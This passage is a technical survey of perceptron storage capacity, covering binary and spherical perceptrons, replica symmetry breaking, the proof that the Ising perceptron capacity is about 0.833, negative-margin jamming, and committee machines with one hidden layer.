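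φ = −ψ(1 − q)/2 + ∫ Dt ln(2 cosh(√ψ t)) + α ∫ Dt ln H((κ + √q t)/√(1 − q)),

evaluated where its derivatives with respect to q and ψ are zero. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, recover this formula with the cavity method, which explains its terms. A new weight feels a push h from the existing patterns toward +1 or −1, and ψ is the variance of h across weights. Summing over the weight's two values gives the factor 2 cosh(h). New patterns contribute the last term, which is the same as on the sphere, and the first term is a correction.

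Averaged over the solutions, a weight with push h equals tanh(h), so q is the average of tanh²(h). Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, combines this with the condition on ψ into a single equation,

ψ(1 − q)² = α B(q),

where B(q) is an explicit integral. At κ = 0, B falls from 2/π to ½ as q goes from 0 to 1. The left side rises with ψ, but never beyond 2/π. When ψ is large, only weights whose push happens to be near zero remain undecided, and they make 1 − q approximately √(2/(πψ)). Nakajima proves that the equation has exactly one solution as long as α/2 is less than 2/π, and none at higher loads. The overlap therefore reaches 1 at α = 4/π, or about 1.27.

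For weights on the sphere, the corresponding equation is q = α B(q). Its left side can rise to 1, which gives Gardner's capacity of 2 at κ = 0. The closing load for binary weights is 2/π times Gardner's capacity at every margin κ ≥ 0. At κ = 0 it exceeds the first-moment bound, so it cannot be the capacity. *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová, 2019) recounts that Gardner and Derrida ran into this contradiction in 1988.

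Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard resolved it the following year by examining the entropy. A negative entropy is possible on the sphere, where it describes a small volume, but on the cube it would mean a number of solutions between zero and one, which is impossible. The table gives the entropy at κ = 0 in bits, next to the first-moment value 1 − α.

| Load α | Overlap q | Entropy (bits per weight) | First-moment value (bits per weight) |
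|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.833 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0 |
| 1.27 | 1 | −∞ | −0.27 |

With 100 weights and 75 patterns, the expected number of solutions is about 34 million, but the typical number is only about 6,000. The entropy reaches zero at a load of about 0.833, and Krauth and Mézard took this to be the capacity. At that load, two typical solutions have an overlap of 0.56, so they still differ on about 22% of their weights.

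### Solutions that stand alone

A negative entropy alone shows only that the formula has failed. The structure of the solution space justifies placing the capacity where the entropy crosses zero. Krauth and Mézard concluded that the solutions form tiny groups far apart, each with too few members to add to the entropy per weight. In replica terms, two solutions from the same group have overlap 1, and two from different groups have the overlap q of the single-overlap calculation. Aubin and colleagues note that this arrangement has the same entropy as the single-overlap formula. The formula therefore counts groups, and its entropy reaches zero at the load where the groups run out.

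Physicists call this structure frozen because no weight in a typical solution can change without misclassifying some pattern. *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (2013) counted the solutions at each distance from a typical one and predicted, more precisely, that no others lie within a distance of it proportional to N, and that this distance grows with the load.

This happens because a binary weight cannot change by a small amount. Suppose a random vector of a million weights happens to fit 500,000 patterns. Flipping one weight turns the vector by 0.002 radians. Each pattern then becomes misclassified with probability 0.002/π, so one flip misclassifies about 320 patterns on average. The chance that a flip misclassifies none is about e^(−318), so almost certainly none of the million possible flips gives another solution.

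Flipping more weights gives more possible combinations but breaks more patterns. There are about e^1018 ways to flip 100 weights, and each has a chance of about e^(−3190) of leaving every pattern intact. The number of broken patterns grows as the square root of the number of flips, which is much faster at first than the logarithm of the number of combinations. There are enough combinations to offset the broken patterns only when the flips amount to a fixed fraction of all the weights. On the sphere, the vector can always be turned by less than the distance to the nearest pattern, which breaks none of them.

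This estimate assumes that the solution is chosen first and the patterns are then drawn to fit it. This procedure favors data sets with many solutions, which are exponentially rare for the binary perceptron, so a proof took until October 2026. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) shows that at every load and margin, the fraction of solutions with another solution within δN flips is at most e^(−c√N), except with a probability that is just as small. The positive constants δ and c depend on the load and the margin.

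Gong and Li's main technique is to make the number of patterns random, with a Poisson distribution. The numbers of patterns that rule out different sets of corners are then independent. Two neighboring solutions can coexist only if no pattern separates them. Since a pattern can only remove solutions, data sets without separating patterns tend to have more solutions, so any one pair makes up a smaller share of them. This lets Gong and Li bound the share of solutions with close neighbors without knowing how many solutions there are. Their bound has half the exponent of the estimate above, which is still enough in the example with 100 flips.

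The theorem covers only typical solutions. An exponentially small fraction of solutions may lie in large connected clusters, and *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) suggests that when efficient algorithms succeed, they do so by finding these clusters.

### Outputs confined to a band

Aubin and colleagues made the capacity much easier to find by changing the condition for fitting a pattern. In their symmetric binary perceptron, a pattern is fitted if the output w·x/√N lies between −κ and κ. Labels no longer matter, because reversing the sign of an input leaves this condition unchanged.

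A random weight vector fits one pattern with probability p = Pr(|Z| ≤ κ), where Z is a standard normal variable. The expected number of solutions is 2^N p^(αN), and it stops growing with N at

α_c = −ln 2 / ln p.

For κ = 1, p is 0.683. Each pattern uses up log₂(1/0.683) = 0.55 of the N bits in the weights, so the bits run out at 1/0.55, or about 1.82 patterns per weight. The capacity is 0.72 for κ = 0.5 and about 14.9 for κ = 2. The first-moment argument proves only that no solutions exist above the capacity, but in the symmetric model solutions do exist at every load below it.

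To show this, Aubin and colleagues use the second moment, which is the mean of the squared number of solutions. If S is the number of solutions, then

Pr(S > 0) ≥ (mean of S)² / (mean of S²).

The mean of S² counts ordered pairs of weight vectors that both fit the data. Sort the pairs by the fraction β of weights on which they agree. The number of pairs at each β, times the probability that both members fit, grows as exp(N[ln 2 + F(β)]), with

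F(β) = −β ln β − (1 − β) ln(1 − β) + α ln p₂(β),

where p₂(β) is the probability that both vectors fit one pattern. Two unrelated vectors agree on half their weights, and there p₂ = p². If F is greatest at β = ½, unrelated pairs dominate the count. The mean of S² is then at most a constant times the square of the mean of S, and a solution exists with a probability that stays above zero as N grows.

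The main alternative to β = ½, where the two vectors are unrelated, as the maximum of F is β = 1, where they are identical. Since F(½) = ln 2 + 2α ln p and F(1) = α ln p, F(½) is larger exactly when ln 2 + α ln p > 0, which is the condition α < α_c. F must also have a local maximum at β = ½. At κ = 1 this holds up to a load of 1.99, above the capacity of 1.82, and a similar inequality holds for every κ. Aubin and colleagues took as a numerical hypothesis that F has no other peak as high as F(½).

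*Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (Perkins and Xu, 2021) proved that the transition at α_c is sharp and that typical solutions are isolated, under an assumption about one explicit function. Shortly afterward, *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) removed the assumption. It proved that the number of solutions divided by its mean converges to a lognormal random variable, so the typical number stays within a constant factor of the mean and the transition is sharp. In this model one can also draw a solution first and then patterns that fit it, which makes it easy to prove that typical solutions are isolated.

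Symmetry under reversing all the weights does not guarantee that simple counting gives the capacity. Aubin and colleagues also studied the opposite rule, which has the same symmetry but requires every output to lie outside the band. Simple counting gives the capacity for this rule only when κ is below about 0.817. At κ = 1 the first-moment bound is 0.604, but the maximum of F moves away from β = ½ at a load of 0.430, where pairs with a different agreement begin to dominate the second moment. Aubin and colleagues conclude that finding the exact capacity for κ above about 0.817 requires an infinite hierarchy of overlaps.

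In the one-sided perceptron, the method fails at every load. At κ = 0, the probability that two vectors both fit a pattern is ¼ when they are unrelated and rises steadily as they become more alike. The slope of F at β = ½ is 4α/π, which is positive for any α above zero, so related pairs always dominate the mean of S². In the band model, strongly opposed vectors are as likely as similar ones to both fit a pattern, so the slope at ½ is zero. At a load of 0.5, the one-sided count peaks at pairs that agree on about 64% of their weights, and the mean of S² exceeds the square of the mean by a factor of about e^(0.043N). With 1,000 weights, the inequality guarantees only that a solution exists with probability at least about 10^(−19).

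*Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron* (Huang, 2024) traces the failure to the center of the solutions, meaning the average of all of them. In the band model, −w is a solution whenever w is, so the center is exactly zero. In the one-sided model, the solutions lean toward the labeled patterns, so the center lies far from zero in a direction that depends on the data. Rare data sets with unusual centers have so many solutions that they dominate both moments.

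### The proof of 0.833

For almost thirty years, the rigorous bounds were too loose to confirm Krauth and Mézard's value. Kim and Roche in 1998 and Talagrand in 1999 proved only that the capacity at κ = 0 lies between some small positive number ε and 1 − ε.

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity Lower Bound for the Ising Perceptron*, supplied the lower bound by repairing the second-moment method. They first run a fixed number of steps of approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that estimates the average value of each weight over the solution space. They then treat its output as known and count only weight vectors with prescribed overlaps with it. Fixing the center removes the fluctuations that make the ordinary second-moment method fail. The problem then reduces to a function of one variable, λ, which plays the role of F in the band model. If the function is negative except at λ =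 0, for unrelated pairs, and λ = 1, for identical ones, then below 0.833 a solution exists with a probability that stays above zero. Ding and Sun supported this condition with ordinary numerical integration but did not prove it.

Ding and Sun's "with positive probability" could still mean a probability of only 10%. Xu (2019), in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model*, closed this gap for patterns with entries of +1 and −1 by showing that the probability of having no solution rises sharply as patterns are added. If it rose gradually, a general theorem would produce a small set of special patterns whose addition almost certainly eliminates every solution. But flipping the signs of input entries or reordering them leaves the model unchanged, and after such operations nearly every small set of random patterns closely resembles the special set. A modest number of extra random patterns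 would therefore have the same effect, which contradicts a gradual rise. Nakajima and Sun extended Xu's theorem to Gaussian and many other kinds of patterns and showed that the threshold's location is the same for all of them in the limit of large N. Xu's theorem strengthens Ding and Sun's "with positive probability" to "almost certainly", but it does not supply an upper bound, because a sharp threshold could still drift as N grows.

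The upper bound was harder to prove. Ding and Sun could show that solutions exist by counting only the convenient ones, but a proof that none exist has to account for all of them. In 2024 Altschuler and Tikhomirov lowered the unconditional bound to 0.847, and Huang proved a conditional bound of 0.833. Huang used a planted model that fixes a candidate center and draws data consistent with it, rather than starting from a chosen solution. The hard step is to show that any event exponentially unlikely in this model is also unlikely for ordinary random data, which requires proving that a typical data set has essentially one such center. In the planted model, the expected number of solutions vanishes above 0.833, provided that an explicit function of two variables is never positive.

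By 2024, the capacity result depended on two numerical conditions. In 2025, Nakajima proved a uniqueness theorem, with help from the AI model GPT-5, that made the capacity value cleaner to define. Ding and Sun had needed a computer check to show that the overlap equations have a single solution near 0.833. Nakajima's proof is analytic and covers every load up to 4/π and, for every margin κ ≥ 0, every load up to the corresponding closing load. It does not settle the two numerical conditions.

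In July 2026, Shmalo verified both with interval arithmetic and completed the proof in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*. In interval arithmetic, the computer keeps guaranteed lower and upper limits for every number. If the upper limit of a function over a small cell is negative, the function is negative throughout that cell.

Two features of Huang's condition prevented a direct check. First, the function extends over an infinite plane and approaches zero slowly in some directions, so no finite number of cells covers it. Shmalo changed coordinates to map the whole plane into a bounded region. Second, the function equals zero at its maximum, so no limits, however tight, can show that it is negative there. Near that point, Shmalo instead proved that an upper bound on the function is concave along every ray from the maximum. Since the bound starts at zero with zero slope, it cannot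 rise above zero.

Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of this work in long unattended sessions. They also corrected constants in a lemma from the preprint of Ding and Sun's paper. Interval arithmetic protects against rounding errors but not against wrong formulas. Independent cross-checks caught two wrong formulas, one with a wrong sign, and both were corrected before the final calculations.

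The result places the capacity at κ = 0 between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, for both Gaussian patterns and the ±1 patterns that Krauth and Mézard studied. Huang's theorem also gives an upper bound for other margins, but the bound depends on numerical conditions that change with κ, and Shmalo verified them only for κ = 0.

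## Negative margins: when the solution space is not convex

When weights can only be plus or minus one, the solution space is not convex because the weights cannot vary continuously. With continuous weights on the sphere, it is no longer convex when the margin κ is negative, which lets patterns lie slightly on the wrong side of the hyperplane.

A negative margin makes the patterns much easier to fit. Gardner's formula gives a capacity, again in patterns per real-valued weight, of 2 at κ = 0, 4.77 at κ = −0.5 and 43.8 at κ = −1.5. The last two values are too high, and correcting them requires a more detailed description of how the solutions are arranged relative to one another.

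### A particle among random obstacles

Grains poured into a jar lock in place at some density, a transition physicists call jamming. *The simplest model of jamming* (2015) reduces jamming to a single particle that must avoid spherical obstacles at fixed random positions, and shows that this problem is equivalent to the perceptron.

The particle's position is the weight vector w on the sphere. Each pattern is an obstacle that excludes a round cap, the set of weight vectors that give the pattern a stability below κ. The cap covers 69% of the sphere at κ = 0.5, half at κ = 0, 31% at κ = −0.5 and 6.7% at κ = −1.5. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) describes the constraint as a minimum distance that the particle must keep from every obstacle. Adding patterns adds obstacles, and raising the margin enlarges them. Either change can jam the particle, and the capacity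 is the load at which it has no room left.

The obstacle picture also shows why convexity fails for negative κ. Each forbidden cap is then smaller than a hemisphere, so the shortest arc between two allowed points can pass through it, and the particle has to go around. With enough obstacles, the paths around them can also be blocked, and the solution space may split into disconnected regions.

Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, recall that the solution space is still star-shaped at very low loads, meaning that it contains a solution from which the shortest arc to any other solution stays inside the space. Kent-Dobias (2025) studies the shape at higher loads by counting the spheres that fit into the solution space in a unique way, either wedged in at a fixed radius or inscribed with a variable one. The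 ratio of the two counts constrains the topology, and for the spherical perceptron it shows at least two topologically different regimes.

### More contacts than weights

Counting the patterns that lie exactly at the margin shows that Gardner's formula cannot be right for κ < 0. In the single-overlap theory, there are N such patterns when the volume closes at κ = 0. In the obstacle picture, these are the patterns in contact with the particle, and the fraction of all patterns in contact equals the probability that a standard normal variable is below κ.

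At κ = −0.5, 31% of the 4.77N patterns are contacts. Each contact is a linear equation for w, and N weights cannot satisfy the resulting 1.47N random equations. At κ = −1.5 the theory implies 2.9 equations per weight. The single solution it predicts at the load where the solution space closes therefore does not exist for any negative margin.

A jammed packing of frictionless spheres is isostatic, meaning that the number of contacts equals the number of coordinates they have to fix. *The simplest model of jamming* finds that the perceptron with negative κ is also isostatic when jammed, with one contact per weight. It also finds that a single overlap no longer describes the solutions near capacity as soon as κ is negative. Near the jamming point, several quantities follow power laws, and *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* reports that their exponents equal those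 of hard spheres in infinitely many dimensions.

### The distribution of overlaps

Once the solutions form clusters, the overlap of two random solutions depends on whether they come from the same cluster, so a distribution of overlaps must replace the single number q.

Sorting all pairs of solutions from least to most similar is a convenient way to record the distribution of their overlaps. The function q(x) gives the overlap of the pair a fraction x of the way through this order, so q(0.5) is the median overlap. In the replica-symmetric case, q(x) is constant. Suppose instead that q(x) equals 0.5 up to x = 0.2, rises steadily to 0.9 at x = 0.6 and then stays there. Then 20% of pairs have overlap 0.5, 40% have overlap 0.9, and the other 40% lie in between.

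The simplest non-constant q(x) comes from one step of replica symmetry breaking. Two solutions from the same cluster have overlap q1, and two from different clusters have a smaller overlap q0. The replica calculation represents this by sorting the n replicas into groups of size m. Each replica has m − 1 partners in its own group among n − 1 others, so the share of pairs with overlap q1 is (m − 1)/(n − 1), which becomes 1 − m as n goes to zero. In this limit, m lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability that two random solutions lie in different clusters. The function q(x) equals q0 below x = m and q1 above.

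With L = 1 − q1 + m(q1 − q0), the entropy becomes

φ = ½ [ q0/L + (1 − 1/m) ln(1 − q1) + (1/m) ln L ] + (α/m) ∫ Dz ln ∫ Dt [H((κ + √q0 z + √(q1 − q0) t)/√(1 − q1))]^m,

minimized over q0, q1 and m. Here z stands for what all the clusters have in common and t for what distinguishes one from another. A new pattern removes a different share of each cluster, and the power m determines how much the large clusters count in the average. Setting q1 = q0 brings back the single-overlap formula.

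Each cluster may consist of smaller clusters. A second step divides every group of replicas into subgroups, a third divides the subgroups, and each step adds another value to q(x). Giorgio Parisi introduced this scheme around 1980 for spin glasses. When the number of steps goes to infinity, q(x) can rise continuously from a smallest overlap q_m to a largest overlap q_M. Physicists call this full replica symmetry breaking. The clusters then form a tree, and the overlap of two solutions depends on how far down the tree their branches separate.

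In this limit the nested averages turn into a differential equation. Let f(q, h) be the average logarithm of the share of volume that survives a new pattern, for a cluster in which solutions have overlap q and the pattern has mean stability h. At the finest level,

f(q_M, h) = ln H((κ − h)/√(1 − q_M)),

which is the cavity expression from Gardner's theory. Moving up to larger clusters,

∂f/∂q = −½ [ ∂²f/∂h² + x(q) (∂f/∂h)² ],

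where x(q) is the share of pairs with overlap at most q. The first term averages over the smaller clusters inside a larger one. The second gives extra weight to the subclusters that lose the least volume. At q_m, averaging f over h gives the contribution of each pattern to the entropy.

Annesi and colleagues solve the equations by iteration. They guess q(x), solve for f from q_M down to q_m, compute how the stabilities of the patterns spread out from q_m up to q_M, and use the result to update q(x). Their calculations use 100 steps in place of a continuous function.

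### When the single overlap becomes unstable

For any κ < 0, a single overlap still describes the typical solutions, but only up to a definite load. One can find this load by checking whether a small difference between solutions grows.

Suppose that the solutions separate into two groups that differ very slightly. The mean stability of each pattern then differs a little between the groups. A pattern that every solution satisfies comfortably hardly responds to this. A pattern pressed against the margin responds strongly, and its response changes the weights. The size of the response is a number between 0 and 1,

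R(u) = r(u)(r(u) − u), with r(u) = G(u)/H(u) and u = (κ + √q t)/√(1 − q),

where G is again the normal density. The responses of different patterns have unrelated signs, so their squares add up, and one round of responses multiplies the squared difference between the groups by α ∫ Dt R(u)². As long as this factor is below 1, the difference dies out. When it exceeds 1, the difference grows and the single overlap splits. Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless found this kind of instability in a spin glass in 1978, and physicists call the load where it sets in the de Almeida–Thouless line.

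As the volume shrinks to zero, R tends to 1 for patterns in contact and to 0 for all others, so the factor becomes the number of contacts per weight. The condition that at most N patterns touch the particle is therefore the stability condition at q = 1. At κ = 0 the factor reaches 1 exactly at the capacity of 2, and for positive margins it stays below 1 throughout.

For negative margins, the instability sets in at a lower load than Gardner's capacity. Solving the two conditions numerically at κ = −0.5 gives a load of about 3.95 for the instability, where two typical solutions have an overlap of 0.90 and are 26 degrees apart. At κ = −1.5 the instability sets in at a load of about 18.7, less than half of Gardner's 43.8, and the overlap there is 0.50. The instability changes how the solutions are spread over the sphere, but they remain plentiful far beyond this load.

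### The phase diagram

In 2017, Silvio Franz and coworkers determined the form of q(x) at each load and margin. Annesi and colleagues recalculated the resulting diagram and added a line to it. For every negative margin, there is a single overlap at low loads, and the form of q(x) at higher loads depends on how negative the margin is.

| Margin κ | Stages after the single overlap, as the load rises |
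|---|---|
| From 0 to about −1.5 | A continuous range of overlaps; toward the lower end of this interval, a gap then opens in the range |
| From about −1.5 to about −2 | Two overlaps, which separate gradually; then the Gardner phase |
| Below about −2 | Very many clusters; then a few dominant clusters with two overlaps; then the Gardner phase |

For margins just below zero, the single overlap value q gradually spreads into a range, which widens until capacity. For margins between about −1.5 and −2, it instead splits into two values, q0 and q1, which also move apart gradually.

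For margins below about −2, the solution space breaks up abruptly, as theories of glass describe for a cooling liquid. At a first threshold in the load, it divides into exponentially many clusters. The entropy formula still holds, because two random solutions almost never come from the same cluster, so their overlap remains the single value q. This corresponds to one-step breaking with m = 1. At a higher load, a small number of clusters holds most of the volume. Two random solutions then have a fair chance of sharing a cluster, and m falls below 1.

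As the load rises further, these clusters break into a hierarchy of smaller ones. Physicists call this the Gardner phase, after an instability that Elizabeth Gardner found in a spin-glass model in 1985. In this phase, q(x) stays at a low value, jumps, and then rises continuously. Two solutions from different large clusters have the low overlap, while two from the same large cluster have an overlap in the continuous range above the jump. Almost no pairs have an overlap between the low value and that range.

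Annesi and colleagues added the line that marks where this gap first opens, starting from a continuous range. They follow the slope of q(x) at the point where it begins to rise. As the load increases, this slope grows without limit and then turns negative. A negative slope is impossible because q(x) lists overlaps in increasing order, so the true q(x) must jump there. They find no gap at κ = −1.27 and a load of about 18, but they do find one at κ = −1.4 and a load of about 26.7.

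The gap concerns only typical pairs of solutions. Rare pairs may still have the missing overlaps, so the gap does not imply the overlap gap property, which rules out all pairs with those overlaps. In the binary perceptron, typical pairs have a gap at every load above zero. The distinction matters for algorithms. *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* (2020) gives a message-passing method that provably finds solutions up to capacity when the typical overlaps have no gap.

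### Locating the capacity by pressure

The capacity is the load at which q_M reaches 1. Setting q_M = 1 in the full equations gives a system that is hard to solve numerically, so Annesi and colleagues calculate a different quantity at loads below capacity and extrapolate.

In the obstacle picture, the natural quantity is a pressure. The pressure of a gas measures how fast its free energy rises as its container shrinks. Raising κ inflates every obstacle and shrinks the room available to w, so the corresponding quantity for the perceptron is

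p = −(1/α) ∂φ/∂κ,

the entropy lost per pattern when the margin increases slightly. Near capacity, the entropy falls like a multiple of ln(α_c(κ) − α). Differentiating with respect to κ gives a pressure that grows like 1/(α_c − α), so its inverse falls to zero along a straight line. Annesi and colleagues compute 1/p from the 100-step solution at several loads close to capacity, fit a line and read off where it reaches zero. The inverse-distance law is a prediction from the physics of jamming that nobody had proved when they used it, and their computed points follow it closely.

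The table compares the results with those of the cruder schemes. The one-step values come from the formula above in the limit where the volume of solutions shrinks to zero. In that limit, m goes to zero in proportion to 1 − q1, leaving two parameters to minimize over.

| Margin κ | Single overlap unstable above | Capacity, single overlap | Capacity, one step | Capacity, full scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
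| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.95 | 4.77 | 4.70 | about 4.7 |
| −1.5 | 18.7 | 43.8 | 36.6 | just over 36 |

At κ = −0.5, Gardner's formula overestimates the capacity by less than 2%, although the replica-symmetric description behind it fails from a load of 3.95 onward. At κ = −1.5 the overestimate is about 20%, and one step of replica symmetry breaking removes nearly all of it. The two margins also lie in different parts of the phase diagram, since near capacity the overlaps form a continuous range at κ = −0.5 but have a gap at κ = −1.5. At both margins, gradient descent stopped finding solutions at a load below the capacity computed with full replica symmetry breaking.

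### What has been proved

Shcherbina and Tirozzi's theorem covers only κ ≥ 0, because its proof relies on convexity from the first step. Stojnic's shorter argument has two halves, and the one that compares the perceptron with a simpler random problem does not need convexity. It still shows that no solution exists above the load given by Gardner's formula, so the formula is a rigorous upper bound on the capacity for negative margins. Stojnic concluded in *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) that the negative case may be more combinatorial in nature and harder than the positive one. *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity* (2023) extends the comparison method and lowers the estimate below Gardner's value. Montanari, Zhong and Zhou proved other upper bounds.

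In 2026 mathematicians obtained the full formula. The results concern a softened problem in which each pattern that misses the margin costs a penalty β instead of ruling out the weight vector:

Z = ∫ dμ(w) exp(−β × number of patterns with stability below κ).

A small β corresponds to a high temperature in physics, and letting β grow without limit recovers the original problem. According to Chen and Mourrat (2026), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, two groups derived a variational formula for the limit of (1/N) ln Z on the sphere, valid at every load and temperature. Aronow and Lopatto did so in a paper that also treats the capacity, isostatic jamming and full replica symmetry breaking. OpenAI did so in a preprint of September 24, 2026, which has a companion for binary weights. Daniel Fu and Youngtak Sohn proved formulas for both kinds of weights when the cost function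 is smooth enough and varies at random from pattern to pattern.

The limit is the minimum, over all nondecreasing functions q(x), of the entropy that Parisi's scheme assigns to q(x), with the finite penalty included. No part of this formula has to be guessed any longer. Because it is a minimum, every trial function gives a rigorous upper bound on the entropy. The best constant q(x) gives Gardner's value, and allowing each additional step either lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged.

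Chen and Mourrat explain why a formula of this type holds even though the cost function has no helpful convexity. They introduce a parameter t that gradually turns on the interaction between weights and patterns. The logarithm of Z, with extra random fields added, then satisfies an equation of the form

∂u/∂t = ∇₁u · ∇₂u,

where ∇₁ refers to the fields acting on the weights and ∇₂ to those acting on the patterns. At t = 0 the two do not interact, so the starting value is a sum of one function for each. Classical formulas solve such equations only when the starting value as a whole is convex or concave, or when the right-hand side is. Chen and Mourrat prove that it is enough for one of the two functions to be convex. The function for the weights is convex for both the sphere and the cube, and κ affects only the other one. Their own complete proof covers a restricted class of cost functions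 with binary weights, and they describe the steps that remain for the general case.

A variational formula does not by itself reveal the shape of the minimizing q(x), and proving that q(x) has no gaps can be a separate, difficult problem. Parisi devised the scheme for a spin glass, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026) proved that without an external field, the overlaps in this model fill an entire interval starting at zero at every temperature below the transition. The main difficulty was excluding gaps. In the perceptron, the typical overlaps do have gaps at some loads and margins.

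### The fewest errors beyond capacity

Above capacity, every weight vector violates some patterns. In the softened problem, the weight vectors with the fewest violations dominate Z when β is large, so −(1/N) ln Z divided by αβ tends to the smallest achievable fraction of violated patterns as β grows. The 2026 formula therefore determines this fraction too.

At κ = 0, Cover's count of separable labelings gives a lower bound on the error fraction ε. A labeling that the neuron fits with error fraction ε differs from a separable one in at most εP places. At a load of 3, about 2^(0.918P) of the 2^P labelings are separable, so to reach nearly all of them, each separable labeling must have at least 2^(0.082P) labelings within εP label changes. This requires ε to be at least 1%.

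The single-overlap theory gives a stronger bound. In Clark and Sompolinsky's derivation, the weights raise each random stability η that falls short up to κ, and α times the mean square of these corrections must equal 1. Beyond capacity this budget is too small for all the patterns. The cheapest choice is to correct every pattern whose shortfall is below some cutoff a and give up on the rest:

α ∫ from κ − a to κ of Dη (κ − η)² = 1, with error fraction Pr(η < κ − a).

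With an infinite cutoff, this is Gardner's formula. At κ = 0 and a load of 3, the cutoff is 1.85 and the neuron misclassifies 3.3% of the patterns.

| Load α (κ = 0) | Lower bound from Cover's count | Lower bound from a single overlap | Achieved by fitting 2N patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 6.2% | 25% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 30% |

The last column comes from a crude strategy that fits just under 2N patterns perfectly and ignores the others, half of which are then classified correctly by chance.

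The single-overlap value is only a lower bound because it leads to the same contradiction as Gardner's formula at negative margins. At a load of 3, the single-overlap theory predicts that 47% of the patterns lie exactly on the decision boundary, or 1.4 per weight. *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity* likewise concludes that replica symmetry must break when the neuron stores patterns with errors, even at margins where replica symmetry holds below capacity.

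*Critical jammed phase of the linear perceptron* (2019) uses the total depth of the violations as the cost, instead of their number. It finds a phase above capacity in which every local minimum of this cost has exactly one contact per weight, so the number of contacts stays at its limit. In this phase, the amounts by which patterns narrowly meet or miss the margin follow power laws with the same exponents as at the jamming transition.

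## Networks with one hidden layer

The solution space of a single neuron is convex as long as the margin κ is not negative. With a hidden layer, it is not convex even at zero margin, because the network can fit the same pattern in many different ways.

Most of the theory concerns committee machines. A committee machine has K hidden units. Unit l adds up its weighted inputs to a total τ_l and applies an activation function φ to it. The output of the network is

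sign[ (c_1 φ(τ_1) + … + c_K φ(τ_K)) / √K ].

Each c_l is a constant, +1 or −1, so training changes only the weights between the inputs and the hidden units. The name comes from the original case, in which φ is the sign function and every c_l is 1, so the majority vote of the hidden units determines the label.

In a tree committee machine, each hidden unit receives its own separate group of N/K inputs, so the network has N weights and its load is P/N. In a fully connected committee machine, every hidden unit receives all N inputs, so the network has NK weights and its load is P/(NK). With 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, a load of 2 means 20,000 patterns for the tree and 2 million for the fully connected network. The weight vector of each hidden unit has a fixed length, which makes τ_l a standard normal variable for a random input. The calculations for wide networks take N and P to infinity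 first and K afterwards, so K is large but much smaller than N.

### Many ways to fit one pattern

In a tree with three hidden sign units, the three outputs for a given input are its internal representation. Four of the eight possible representations have a majority of +1, so any of these four gives the label +1. For an odd number K of units and P patterns, 2^((K−1)P) lists of internal representations, one per pattern, give the right labels.

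Once such a list is fixed, each hidden unit must solve its own perceptron problem, reproducing a given labeling of the inputs it sees. The solutions to each problem form a convex cone, so the solutions for one list form a convex cell. The solution space of the whole network is the union of the nonempty cells. Monasson and Zecchina built their theory of these networks on this decomposition in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*.

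Each unit has N/K weights, so by Cover's theorem it can reproduce almost any labeling of fewer than 2N/K patterns. Nearly all the lists therefore have solutions at loads below 2/K. At higher loads, fewer and fewer lists have solutions, but the network has a solution as long as at least one list does.

Some cells touch because, when a pattern has three correct votes, one unit can change its vote without changing the output. A path can then lead from one cell into the next. In the parity machine, a related network whose output is the product of the hidden outputs, changing any single vote reverses the output, so every cell is isolated.

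### The Mitchison–Durbin bound

In 1989 Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin extended Cover's count to networks of this kind. In a tree, one hidden unit can label its P inputs in at most C(P, N/K) ways, so K units together can produce at most C(P, N/K)^K lists of internal representations. Each list gives a single labeling at the output. The network therefore cannot produce most of the 2^P labelings unless C(P, N/K)^K is at least about 2^P. For large N this becomes

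αK ln(αK) − (αK − 1) ln(αK − 1) ≥ α ln 2.

For K = 1 the condition gives Cover's limit of 2 patterns per weight. For K = 3 it gives about 5.4, and for many hidden units the bound grows like log₂ K plus slower-growing terms. The condition does not depend on how the network combines the hidden outputs, so it also holds for the parity machine. It is unchanged for a fully connected network, as long as the load counts all NK weights.

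### The estimate that broke the bound

In 1992 Barkai, Hansel and Sompolinsky extended Gardner's calculation to committee machines with sign units, as did Engel and co-workers. Assuming that all pairs of solutions have the same overlap, the theory gives a capacity of 4.02 for a tree with three hidden units.

This number can be interpreted by comparing the committee with the perceptron. In a perceptron at capacity, the weights correct every random stability that falls short of the required margin, and the mean squared correction per pattern equals 1/α. In a committee of three units, a pattern with a wrong majority needs only enough changed votes to reverse it, and the units whose totals lie nearest zero need the smallest corrections. The one pattern in eight that starts with three correct votes keeps them. Every other pattern ends with two correct votes and one wrong one.

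Each unit therefore agrees with the label on 71% of the patterns, but two units agree with each other on only 42%, less often than if their outputs were random. *Storage capacity of correlated perceptrons* lists the same correlations for the three-unit committee and describes how such correlations allow a division of labor between the hidden units.

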